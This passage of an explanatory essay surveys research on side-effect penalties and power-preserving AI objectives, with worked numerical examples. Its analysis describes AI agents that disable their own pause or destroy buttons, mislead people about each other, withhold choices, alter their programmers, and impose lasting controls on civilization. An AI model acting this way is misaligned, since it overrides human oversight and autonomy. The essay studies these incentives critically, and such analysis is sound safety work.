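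The same rule would make the agent in the sushi restaurant leave the dish alone, because it would share in the human's reward for eating. But this works only if the agent is right about what the human wants. If it believed that the human would rather look at the dish than eat it, it would have a reason to take the dish away. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that wrong guesses about other people's rewards can make the agent harmful, and that different people's rewards may not be on the same scale. (*Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), also defines side effects by what they do to other agents' ability to act, but for agents that plan instead of learning by trial and error.)

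Caring about one person can also lead the agent to obstruct another. In one example, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, and the owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through. With a caring coefficient of 1 for the owner, the agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third person to take the long way too. The fence saves the owner 20 points, which the agent counts as 200. The agent does better by building the fence once the coefficient is a little above 2.5.

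### Measuring power without knowing what people want

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) argue that human goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them, so an AI should protect people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals rather than guess what they want. Their objective replaces the task reward altogether.

A goal g is a set of states that somebody might want the world to be in. *Goal-attainment capability*, C, is the discounted probability that the person reaches the goal:

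C(s) = 1 if the goal is already attained in state s

C(s) = γₕ · E[C(s′)] otherwise, where s′ is the next state

(C is 0 if the world has reached a final state without the goal.) The discount factor γₕ reflects the person's patience. The expected value E comes from a model of how the person would act if they had this goal, including the mistakes they would make, and of what the AI and other people would do. Individual power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

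I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If a person can choose between two goals and be sure of attaining either, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2 and their power is 1 bit. If they can instead choose between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two different goals, there are four goals with a capability of 0.5 each. The sum is then 4 × 0.5² = 1 and their power is 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both situations would give 1 bit. The larger exponent gives the AI a reason to make outcomes dependable.

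This measure handles the locked room better than reachability does. Suppose a person has four goals, and one requires getting into the room. With their own key, they have log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If the AI holds the only key and opens the door half the time, the sum falls from 4 to 3.25, and their power falls to 1.7 bits.

However, if the AI always opens the door when asked, the person is back to 2 bits, because C depends only on how likely the outcome is. Someone who depends on the AI for everything therefore counts as no less powerful than someone who doesn't, as long as the AI keeps serving them. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that at each step it has a small chance of breaking down or turning against people, which would discourage it from making people dependent.

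For several people, total power is

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

with one term for each person. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the AI protects people who have little power. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, so the terms add up to ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them loses that bit, their term alone becomes 1, and no gain for the other can bring the total back down. The AI therefore cannot justify taking away one person's last choice by giving another person more.

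The AI adds up power over time, using its own discount factor γᵣ, and favors actions that lead to more of it. It doesn't always pick the highest-scoring action, to guard against errors in its model and aspects of power that the formula misses.

In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested the idea in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a human and their goal. Without knowing the goal, the AI fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way in all five training runs. This shows that the objective can produce useful help, but the test did not cover any of the more worrying situations they analyze theoretically.

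### What the objective would lead an AI to do

| Behavior | Support |
|---|---|
| Asks for confirmation before obeying | Proof for one person and an AI that cares only about present power |
| Commits itself to a plan in advance | Proof for one perfectly rational person |
| Offers a limited number of options | Proof for one person who makes mistakes |
| Allows pausing but prevents its own destruction | Approximate proof and simulation for one person |
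| Withholds means of self-harm that it expects people to use | Conjecture, with one worked example |
| Gives people false beliefs about each other | Conjecture, with worked examples |

The result on confirmation uses a small game in which a person wants the AI to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The AI chooses a number k and acts once the person has given the same answer k times in a row. If the answers differ, they start again. The person's capability is then

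C = γₕᵏ · pₖ / (1 − γₕᵏ · qₖ)

where pₖ = (1 − ε)ᵏ is the chance of k correct answers and qₖ = 1 − pₖ − εᵏ is the chance that the answers differ. With γₕ = 0.99 and a 10 percent error rate, this gives:

| Answers needed (k) | Chance that the AI does the wrong thing | Capability C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.941 |

The AI therefore asks for confirmation once and then obeys. In the 2025 paper it asked twice, because that version of the formula left out the delay of the first round. With a more patient person (γₕ = 0.999), the AI would ask twice under the new formula as well.

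The AI has to obey in the end because the game gives it no way to refuse. Heitzig and Potham also argue more generally that the AI will eventually obey, because a person could not attain the goals behind their orders if the AI never carried them out. This argument is convincing when A and B leave the person equally free afterwards, but less so when the order itself would reduce what the person can do later.

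An AI that protects people's options would still disable its pause button if it considered its own help valuable enough. Suppose a person has 100 *effective goals* (the sum inside the logarithm) while the AI is helping and 90 while it isn't. A working pause button adds one more, because the person might want to pause the AI. At γᵣ = 0.99, the AI in Heitzig and Potham's simulation left the pause button working if the chance of the person pressing it was below about 1 in 11 per step. It disabled a destroy button unless the person was very unlikely to use it, because destroying the AI would end its help permanently.

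The objective can also reward deception. In one of the 2025 examples, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If they have correct beliefs about each other, one is certain to reach their goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If each wrongly expects the other not to cooperate, both cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. This more equal result scores higher under the objective, so the AI has a reason to mislead them both.

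### A person who wants to give up options for good

People often choose to have fewer options. They take lifelong vows, give away their savings or refuse a treatment that would keep them alive. An AI with this objective would count such a choice as a loss of human power, whether or not the person wanted it.

Heitzig and Potham consider an extreme case in which the AI can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases the person's power, because they can now attain one more goal. Taking it leaves them with a single effective goal, staying alive. The AI has to weigh the small gain from giving them the pill against the chance of a large loss if they later take it.

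The same algebra works for less drastic choices. Suppose the person has x effective goals without the option, x + v while they have it, and y after using it. In the simplest version of the objective (ξ = 1, and no extra weight on keeping power even over time), the AI loses 1 divided by the number of effective goals at every step. It then makes the option available only if the chance p that the person uses it at any given step satisfies

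p < ((1 − γᵣ)/γᵣ) · v · y / ((x + v)(x − y))

With x = 100 and v = 1, the limits are:

| Effective goals left afterwards | Limit on p at γᵣ = 0.9 | Limit on p at γᵣ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 11% | 1% |
| 90 | 1% | 0.09% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 (the coma) | 0.001% | 0.0001% |

The last entry matches Heitzig and Potham's figure of about one in a million. The row above it could describe somebody who wants to take vows that would rule out half of what they could otherwise do. If a step is one day, the AI would let them have this option only if the chance that they would use it on a given day was below 1 in 10,000. In practice, the AI would offer the choice only to people who don't want it.

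The sushi restaurant gives a similar result. Suppose the AI can lock the dish in a glass case, so that the human can reach the six states with an intact dish but not the four without one. If the AI leaves the dish out, the human can reach all ten states until they eat it, and only four afterward. So x = 6, v = 4 and y = 4, and at γᵣ = 0.99 the AI locks up the dish if the human has more than about a 0.8 percent chance of eating it per step. A short-sighted AI would behave better. At any γᵣ below about 0.44, it would leave the dish out even if the human were certain to eat it at the first opportunity, because it would give more weight to the options the human has now.

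Measuring people's options instead of the agent's does not remove the interference incentive. When people are likely to use up their options, a far-sighted AI still has a reason to stop them. Unlike the starting-state baseline, however, this measure gives the AI a reason to let people keep a choice they are unlikely to use.

If the AI had to obey eventually, as in the confirmation game, it would delay such a person instead of refusing. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI that cares about later power asks for confirmation more often, because the person keeps their options while the AI is asking. A few extra questions before an irreversible step may be welcome. However, Heitzig and Potham prove the result only for an AI with no concern for later power, so it doesn't limit how long a far-sighted AI would keep asking.

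Heitzig and Potham acknowledge most of these effects. They reply that the AI would manipulate beliefs, resist being paused or shift power from one time to another only when this increased total human power, so it is "not clear whether" these effects "should be considered undesirable". They defend the strong protection of people with little power by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights, which no benefit to others can outweigh.

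The first reply assumes that power is the right thing to increase, but a person who takes vows disagrees with that. The appeal to rights gives a good reason to stop other people from taking away somebody's last choice, but a weaker reason to stop that person from giving it up, since many rights include the right to give something up.

Their most promising suggestion is to let the AI form beliefs about which goals people have and weight the goals accordingly. Suppose the AI gives a weight w to the goal that the vows would achieve, and taking them rules out every other goal. The person's weighted total is 1 while they can still choose, w after taking the vows, and 1 − w if the AI prevents them. Even if the person is certain to take the vows at the first opportunity, an AI with γᵣ = 0.99 lets them once w is above about one half, which means it thinks the person more likely than not wants this.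 But then the AI has to infer what people want, which the objective was supposed to make unnecessary.

### People the AI isn't trying to help

An AI assistant usually works for one person, and increasing that person's options can reduce other people's. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work.

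To study this, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk toward a goal square, which moves once they reach it, and boxes and walls can block their way. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to help only the user, either by maximizing the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and helping them reach it. They calculated empowerment from a person's position three steps later.

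They then compared the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. If it was lower, the assistant had *disempowered* the bystander. They generated 100 layouts on a 5 × 5 grid for each of four kinds of assistant, and found disempowerment in 27 to 96 percent of them:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
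|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The most capable assistant had both the lowest and the highest rate of harm, depending on its objective, so greater capability did not always mean more harm. For the two weaker assistants, the choice of objective made no statistically significant difference.

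Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the user's way. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them. They did not test this hypothesis separately. If it is right, this second assistant left the bystander alone because of a modeling assumption, not because it gave any weight to the bystander's freedom.

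Some of the disempowerment was accidental. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because that would not have helped the user. Leaving the box there counts as an effect of the assistant here because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved it. It would not count with an inaction baseline.

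The percentages therefore depend on the comparison. The random version of the most capable assistant can also freeze the bystander, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet and may partly explain the 27 percent. The program that generated the layouts chose ones where boxes could trap the user, so the rates don't indicate how often assistants would disempower people elsewhere. The rates also don't measure how much influence the bystanders lost.

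An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 more layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant working only for the user had disempowered the bystander. With the new objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of those 106 and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight but say there is no established way to decide whose empowerment should come first. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them can do.

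## What would these incentives do in an AI charged with protecting civilization?

Nobody has tested a side-effect penalty on an AI responsible for a whole society, and researchers have discussed that scale only through thought experiments. The most detailed are on Arbital's page *Low impact*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the risks of very capable AI. He imagines asking such an AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, measured against an inaction baseline.

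Besides offsetting the cure by keeping the death rate where it was, the AI could lower its penalty by altering its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had ignored the task. It could spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the state it would otherwise have been in. It could also take control of the weather. The atmosphere is chaotic, so anything the AI does eventually moves every molecule of air, but controlling the weather would at least stop its later actions from doing so again. Yudkowsky calls the last three *stasis incentives*.

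In all of these examples, the baseline is what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. The AI is therefore trying to cancel the consequences of its own activity, including people's reactions, rather than keep the world as it was, much like the agent that hid the hammer. In the 2018 post on clinginess, Turner suggested that such an agent might take precautions "throughout the light cone", meaning everywhere its actions could ever have an effect.

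The thought experiments assume an AI that can do all this, and some also assume a measure that counts the position of every atom. Relative reachability and attainable utility count options instead. Moving air around closes off very few options, so the AI would lose most of its reason to tidy up the galaxies. It would still have reason to alter the programmers and cancel out the cure, because the programmers' reactions and a healthier population both change what is possible.

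One scripted human on a small grid is also very different from a civilization. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that research can demonstrate a particular kind of failure, such as a badly specified goal, without showing how likely a catastrophe is.

### From a penalty to a protective mandate

A *protective mandate* is a standing instruction to an AI to keep humanity safe from catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The precipice* (2020) that nuclear weapons made humanity able to destroy itself for the first time, and that humanity's wisdom has not kept up with its power. This is one reason somebody might want such a mandate.

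The gridworld papers don't discuss such an AI, but each part of the penalty has a natural counterpart. The mapping below and the calculations based on it are inferences.

| Part of the penalty | Counterpart in a protective mandate |
|---|---|
| Task reward r | Everything else people want from the AI |
| Baseline s′ | The moment or default course of events that the AI protects |
| Deviation measure d | What counts as a loss of humanity's potential |
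| Weight β | How much safety matters compared with everything else |
| Discount factor γ | How far ahead the AI looks |

An AI protecting civilization would probably look very far ahead. In arguing against rushing into space, Ord estimates that humanity loses about one part in five billion of its potential each year as the universe expands and galaxies drift permanently out of reach. If an AI discounted the future only for this reason, its γ would be about 0.9999999998 per year. In the two-state world, an agent with this γ would block a change if there were more than about a one-in-five-billion chance that somebody would later need the old state.

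Treating a side-effect penalty as a guardian's goal reverses the penalty's purpose. On AXRP, Krakovna described such penalties as a way to keep an AI with some other objective from doing anything drastic. In the comments on Krakovna's 2020 post about baselines, Turner named two purposes, preventing catastrophic power-seeking and preventing ordinary side effects, and considered the first more important. Neither proposed relative reachability as a guardian's goal, so the failure of a penalty in the sushi restaurant doesn't show that a sensibly designed guardian would fail.

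A narrower point carries over from side-effect penalties. If an objective counts losses from any cause, an AI that pursues it has a reason to prevent losses from any cause. That incentive is a defect in a penalty meant to restrain the AI, but an AI charged with protecting civilization is supposed to have it.

Adding a side-effect penalty to the guardian as a separate restraint would not easily solve the problem either. Turner thought that the simplest workable design would keep an AI from gaining much power for itself. But an AI that can stop any catastrophe, including those that people cause, needs a lot of power. A penalty strict enough to keep it from overreaching might also keep it from protecting anyone.

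### Protecting the world as it was

Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and only the AI can deflect it. With a starting-state baseline, the impact would be an enormous deviation from the starting state, so the AI has a reason to deflect the asteroid even if it gets no other reward for doing so. With either inaction baseline, the asteroid also hits in the comparison world, so the AI incurs no penalty for letting it hit. Of the three main baselines, only the starting-state baseline makes the penalty itself protective, and it does so for the same reason that it led agents to take the sushi.

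An AI with this mandate would protect the options that existed when it began operating. With undiscounted reachability, it would have a reason to stop people from doing anything it could not reverse, such as letting a species die out, building a new kind of intelligent machine or sending out a colony that nobody could recall. The easiest way to prevent all of this might be to keep civilization roughly as it is.

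The gridworld agents had no information about what people value, though, whereas a guardian presumably would. Krakovna and colleagues gave every state the same weight in their 2019 experiments, and every possible future task the same probability in 2020. They recognized that people care much more about being able to reach some states than others, and suggested learning a weight for each state from human feedback.

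Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge an agent needs. Stuart Armstrong commented on Krakovna's post that an agent should be able to tell a dead pedestrian, which is bad, from a pigeon that has flown off the road, which is fine. Krakovna replied that a measure of lost options already distinguishes them, because killing the pedestrian removes more options. She agreed that impact measures probably need some of this knowledge, and thought agents might learn part of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

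Better weights would help a guardian decide what to protect, but they would not stop it from freezing the world. Suppose that, in the ten-state restaurant, 99 percent of the weight is on the four states that remain possible after the human has eaten. Under undiscounted relative reachability, eating the dish still makes the other six states unreachable, for a deviation of 0.01. Taking the dish away gives a deviation of zero, even if the human never eats, because the human could still eat it later and so all ten states remain reachable. The measure depends on whether a good state can be reached, not on whether anyone is in it. A guardian using such a measure could therefore prevent people from ever starting a flourishing future, as long as that future remained reachable.

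Discounting penalizes the guardian for the delay, but only slightly if it is patient. A measure that gave credit for being in a good state would remove this particular problem, but it would require the AI to know which states are good, whereas relative reachability only requires it to know which are possible.

The small size of the gridworlds is a better reason for doubt. The restaurant has one dish, and the agent cannot make another. A capable AI could replace many of the things people use up, so it would lose nothing when people used them. It could store seeds before a field became a town, or make a detailed record of a building before its owners demolished it. The more an AI can restore, the fewer human choices are irreversible from its point of view, and the less it gains by interfering.

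This leaves the changes that even a very capable AI could not undo, such as a person's death, a dangerous discovery becoming common knowledge, or a rival AI spreading beyond its control. These changes are rarer than eating a meal, but some of a society's most important decisions involve them.

Turner noted that an agent using attainable utility would ignore a vase broken on the other side of the planet, because something so distant would never affect what the agent could do. That limits how much of the world an ordinary robot would try to preserve, but very little would be too far away to affect what an AI with worldwide reach could do.

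### When the default is ruin

An AI with the inaction baseline has no reason to save the world unless its task reward provides one. Suppose it receives a single reward when it deflects an asteroid that would have ruined the world. From then on, the penalty compares the actual world with the ruined one that would have existed if the AI had done nothing.

Turner and Krakovna discussed a case like this in 2018. Turner had used an asteroid strike to show that an agent with the step-by-step comparison would still be penalized for its own damage when a disaster was coming anyway, unless the disaster would have done the same damage to the same objects at the same moment. In the comments, Turner considered another penalty, which would compare the changes happening in the world with those that would have happened at the same time if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna objected that this would give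 an agent that deflected the asteroid a reason to offset the rescue, because people would carry on with their lives, whereas the comparison world would have no human activity.

A simple example shows how the absolute and truncated measures differ. Suppose civilization has 100 equally weighted possible futures, and only five would remain after the asteroid impact. These five are bleak, but also possible if the asteroid misses. After deflecting the asteroid, the AI could rule out 60 of the 100 futures by imposing controls on people, such as bans on certain kinds of research and travel. The measure is undiscounted and counts the futures that people themselves can bring about.

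| State of the world | Absolute deviation from ruin | Truncated deviation from ruin |
|---|---|---|
| The asteroid hits | 0 | 0 |
| The asteroid misses and people are free | 0.95 | 0 |
| The asteroid misses and the AI imposes controls | 0.35 | 0 |

Under the absolute measure, the AI loses 0.95β for every year in which people are alive and free. It has already collected its reward, so it would do best to bring about the ruin it prevented. If it couldn't do that, it would still gain by imposing controls on people as a partial form of offsetting, because a civilization with 40 possible futures is closer to ruin than one with 100.

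Yudkowsky anticipated this problem for AIs that prevent disasters. If an AI helps stop another AI from turning the Earth into paperclips, its designers would not want the first AI to then restore the original probability of that outcome. The Arbital page also mentions that a more intelligent AI might think of releasing randomly generated hostile AIs to offset its reduction of the danger from such AIs.

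The truncated measure gives the AI no reason to undo the rescue in this example. But it also treats free people and people under strict controls the same, because both are at least as well off as they would have been after the impact. It doesn't penalize any restriction that leaves the five bleak futures open.

The rest of the AI's objective would then determine whether it imposed controls, and a protective mandate would give it a reason to impose them. Suppose the AI earns one point for every year in which civilization survives. Krakovna proposed the same kind of reward to stop the agent from breaking the rescued vase. Suppose also that free people have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying themselves each year, and that controls reduce this to 0.01 percent. At γ = 0.999 per year, the AI's expected discounted total is about 500 points if it leaves people free and about 909 if it controls them.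 The truncated penalty is zero in both cases, so the AI chooses the controls.

A backup system could let an AI avoid the penalty for its controls even under an absolute measure. According to Arbital, Armstrong was the first to notice that if two AIs have the same task, and each would take over if the other failed, each can conclude that it has almost no impact because the other would have done the same thing. A society that depended on an AI for its survival would have good reason to keep a backup. If the backup would impose the same controls, neither AI would lose any reward for them.

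Krakovna suggested, for the vase example, restarting the inaction baseline after each task reward. This would help if the AI received only one reward, for deflecting the asteroid. Later years would then be compared with a world that the AI had saved and left alone, so controls would count as a loss in each of them. But if the AI were rewarded for each year of survival, the baseline would restart every year and become the stepwise one again.

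### Controls that become normal

With the stepwise baseline, the AI in the example loses 0.6β when it imposes the controls, because they rule out 60 of the 100 futures. A year later, the controls are in place whether or not the AI skips its latest action, so they add no further penalty. Under an absolute measure, the AI would lose another 0.6β if it lifted them. Under a truncated measure, lifting them would neither add to the penalty nor reduce it.

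The benefit of the controls, meanwhile, recurs every year. The table shows the penalty needed to deter the AI from imposing them, assuming the same risks as before. One point is the reward for one year of survival.

| Discount factor γ | Expected total if people are free | Expected total under controls | One-time penalty needed | Yearly penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91 | 99 | 8 | 0.08 |
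| 0.999 | 500 | 909 | 409 | 0.45 |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 5,000 | 4,091 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.90 |

A yearly penalty of less than one point would deter the AI however far ahead it looked. A one-time penalty has to be about a thousand times larger for an AI that doesn't discount the future than for one with γ = 0.99. If the designer set β for a short-sighted AI and then lengthened its horizon, the one-time penalty would no longer deter it.

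Raising β creates a different problem under the absolute measure. At γ = 0.999, the one-time penalty would be large enough only if β were above about 680. Deflecting the asteroid changes 95 of the 100 futures, so it would then carry a penalty of about 650 points, more than the 500 points the AI could expect from saving people and leaving them free.

The AI could also avoid most of the penalty by acting early, just as it could by hiding the hammer before moving the vase. Suppose it imposes the controls one year before the asteroid is due, and then deflects the asteroid. When it imposes the controls, both rollouts end in the impact, because they assume the AI does nothing further. The 60 futures that the controls rule out therefore count as a loss only for the year before the impact, so at γ = 0.999 the deviation is 0.0006 instead of 0.6. Deflecting the asteroid then adds nothing to the penalty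 under a truncated measure. This gives the AI a reason to take control of people during an emergency, and no reason to give up control afterwards.

A capable AI might value people's freedom highly and so see some loss in the controls. The yearly penalties in the table show how much it would have to value freedom to leave people free. At γ = 0.999, it would be indifferent between imposing the controls and leaving people free if a year under controls were worth 0.45 points less to it than a year of freedom. An AI that didn't discount the future would leave people free only if freedom made up more than 90 percent of what a year was worth.

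Even an AI that looks very far ahead would not necessarily be overprotective. That depends on how it weighs freedom against survival and how dangerous it thinks people are. If it believed that free people had a 1 percent chance of destroying themselves each year, the 90 percent would rise to 99 percent. An AI that sincerely respected freedom could still restrict people because it had overestimated the risk.

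Making the AI more ethical might not solve the problem, because an AI with higher moral standards than the people it protects may find more in their behavior to prevent. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, Price and Vold want machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, for the sake of safety, and to aim higher than people often do. They then ask whether such an AI would eventually have to police human values, and consider what autonomy people would have to give up.

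### Survival without a future

An AI that counts only years of survival ignores part of what it is meant to protect. Nick Bostrom's original definition of existential risk covers both extinction and anything that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. Ord divides existential catastrophes into those that leave no humans, those that leave no civilization, and those that leave civilization locked into a terrible form.

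Sienicki and Sienicki describe a related outcome called *permanent human disempowerment*, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilization and has no realistic way to get it back. This could happen without a disaster, while people remain alive and prosperous. They might hand over one decision after another until they could no longer reverse the process. Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing over decisions is not disempowerment by itself, because people may still have the right to decide, other systems they could switch to, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

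By these definitions, an AI that permanently froze civilization to protect it could cause an existential catastrophe. A designer could therefore tell the AI to count curtailed potential as a loss. Unlike an AI that counts only survival, it would then have a reason not to impose permanent controls.

The strength of that reason depends on what "potential" means. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define such a catastrophe as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by how likely they are. Suppose the AI could lift its controls at any time but almost certainly never will. A great future is still possible, so in one sense humanity has kept its potential, but most of the expected value is gone.

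Reachability and attainable utility are closer to potential in this sense, because both depend on what the best possible policy could achieve. An AI that used expected value would count a permanent delay as a loss. But it would have to predict what people would do with their freedom and judge how good the results would be, and it could get either wrong.

Even an AI that intended to lift its controls might keep them for a very long time. Suppose people are completely safe under the controls but would have a 10 percent chance of destroying themselves if released today, and that this chance halves with each century of preparation. By Ord's figure, each year of waiting loses about one five-billionth of humanity's potential. The AI would therefore keep the controls until another year reduced the danger by less than that, which would take about 2,200 years.

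People would then be free, with almost all of their potential intact. Because the controls were not permanent, this would not count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's or Ord's definition, even though dozens of generations would have lived under them. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organization Forethought, argues that other events can also have effects that last for astronomically long periods. It calls for more attention to the values, institutions and distributions of power that might become locked in during the coming century. A guardian that ruled for 2,200 years could determine all of these before anyone was free to choose them.

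## Can a protective AI tell which human changes to allow?

The remedies for interference all work by making an agent indifferent to harm it does not cause. Such an agent lets the human in the restaurant eat the sushi, but it would also let the asteroid hit. A guardian exists to prevent harm from other sources, so it cannot adopt these remedies unchanged.

A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues raised a related worry, asking what a good default would be and noting that in many settings doing nothing "could be pessimal" (as bad as possible). Krakovna and colleagues agreed that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, as when an agent stands by while a human driver causes a collision. They use the default to filter out such outcomes because the agent doesn't cause them. This is reasonable for a robot that carries boxes, which can leave road safety to others, but the same filter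 would leave a guardian with nothing to do, because its job is to prevent harm that it doesn't cause.

Schimpf and Fluri (2022) argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that a method for limiting side effects must not rule out every large effect, because an agent sometimes needs to cause one, especially when other agents are around. Their requirements also include working in chaotic worlds that the agent can only partly observe. None of the three leading methods they examined met all the requirements.

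### The diner and the arsonist

Suppose one person is about to eat the last dish in the sushi restaurant, and another is about to burn the restaurant down. Eating the dish makes six of the ten states unreachable, as before, and the fire makes nine unreachable. An AI rewarded for keeping states reachable would gain by stopping either person.

Under the formal definition, taking away the dish and taking away the matches both count as interference, because an agent with no task earns more by doing either than by doing nothing. Adding the reference agent removes both incentives.

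The size of the loss doesn't separate the cases properly either. A designer could tell the AI to step in only when someone is about to make more than eight of the ten states unreachable. The AI would let the diner eat and stop the arsonist. But it would also stop an owner who wanted to demolish the restaurant and retire, and it would ignore a thief who took the diner's dish. People judge these cases by who owns what, who agreed and who gets hurt, and a count of reachable states includes none of this.

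The designer could instead make fire prevention part of the AI's task. Taking the matches would then no longer count as interference, which means departing from the default for a purpose other than the task. But the designer would have to specify which harms the task covers. On AXRP, Krakovna described research on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment", because a general heuristic such as low impact may be easier to capture than everything people want. A protective AI needs to know more about what people want than that heuristic captures.

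### Giving some states more weight

One way to add this knowledge is to use the state weights that Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning from human feedback. If each state x has a weight wₓ, relative reachability becomes

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For the future-task reward, they suggested learning from people how likely each future task is. They tested neither idea.

Weights can make the penalty for a fire much larger than the penalty for a meal, but they can't separate the diner from the thief, because they apply to the outcome and the dish is gone either way. Suppose the weights add up to 1, and the six states with an intact dish have a combined weight of w. With a starting-state baseline, β = 10 and γ = 0.99, a guardian that runs forever loses 1,000w points once the dish is gone. If it loses two points by stopping the diner, it lets the diner eat only when w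 is below 0.002. At that weight, it would also ignore the thief, and it would throw the dish away itself to save two steps. A separate penalty with an inaction baseline could keep the guardian from throwing the dish away, but it would not make the guardian stop the thief.

The weights would also have to encode a lot of information. Arbital calls the question of which variables an AI should leave undisturbed "value-laden". In the comments on Krakovna's post about baselines, Koen Holtman imagined an agent that must drive over either one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. Holtman doubted that adjusting a few constants for lost options could reproduce how people value those lives.

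### Asking first

An agent that doesn't know what people want could ask them. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the world by its features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The agent knows it may change some features and must leave others alone. If it is unsure about a feature, it leaves that feature alone until the user says it may change it.

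In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and slower routes involve opening a door and perhaps moving a box. An algorithm first works out which permissions could affect the robot's choice of route. These are the permissions for the carpet, two boxes and one door. The robot never asks about a third box and another door because permission to change them could not affect its choice.

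The robot then chooses the question that minimizes the most it could miss out on by not asking a different one. For example, if it can ask about only one feature, permission to cross the carpet might save it eight points and permission to move a box three. It asks about the carpet, because it then risks missing at most three points instead of eight. In simulated navigation tasks, the algorithm found better questions than the best earlier heuristic and was faster than a more exhaustive search. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh considered an agent that knows of no safe plan. The agent tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

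Only the robot changes anything in the example house. With other people around, the same rule could make the agent interfere, because it forbids any state where a locked feature differs from its initial value, no matter who changed it. Suppose the agent in the sushi restaurant is allowed to move the dish but isn't sure whether the dish is allowed to disappear. The only plans that satisfy the rule take the dish off the belt before the human can eat it.

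Asking the user would help only if the answer could be specific enough. If the user says only that the dish may disappear, the agent is free to destroy it. Zhang and colleagues mention conditional answers, such as allowing interior doors to be left open as long as the exterior doors stay closed. "Only if the customer eats it" would be such a condition, but their main method assumes a yes or no for each feature.

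A guardian would also have to know whom to ask, since the arsonist would give permission for the fire. The method ranks questions by how much the answers would help the agent with its own task, so a question that matters greatly to the diner but hardly affects the agent's reward would come last.

### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, avoid asking by looking at what people have already done. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. Their algorithm considers possible reward functions for Alice, who used the room before the robot arrived. For each reward function θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would have led to the state s₀ that the robot finds:

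p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

It then chooses the θ that makes s₀ most likely and combines this inferred reward with the robot's task reward.

Such evidence can be strong. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 percent probability that Alice cares about the vase. Suppose also that there is a 90 percent chance she would have broken it by now if she didn't care, and a 5 percent chance if she did. Finding the vase intact then raises the probability that she cares to about 90 percent.

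Shah and colleagues compared their method with two side-effect penalties. The table shows which agents did what the designer wanted.

| Desired behavior | Penalty for differing from the starting state | Relative reachability with the inaction baseline | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase in a room Alice has crossed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave a moving toy train alone | No | Yes | Yes |
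| Harvest apples with no task reward | No | No | Yes |
| Replace the train's battery when the task reward ignores the train | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent with the starting-state penalty immediately broke the train to keep it where it was. The inferred reward gave no weight to the train's position, because the position did not help explain what Alice had done. In the battery test, the train stops unless the robot gives it a new battery. One battery was already gone and the train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and kept it going.

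In these two tests, the method let the train move but prevented it from stopping. A guardian needs to make this kind of distinction, but a default filter cannot, because moving and stopping both happen by default.

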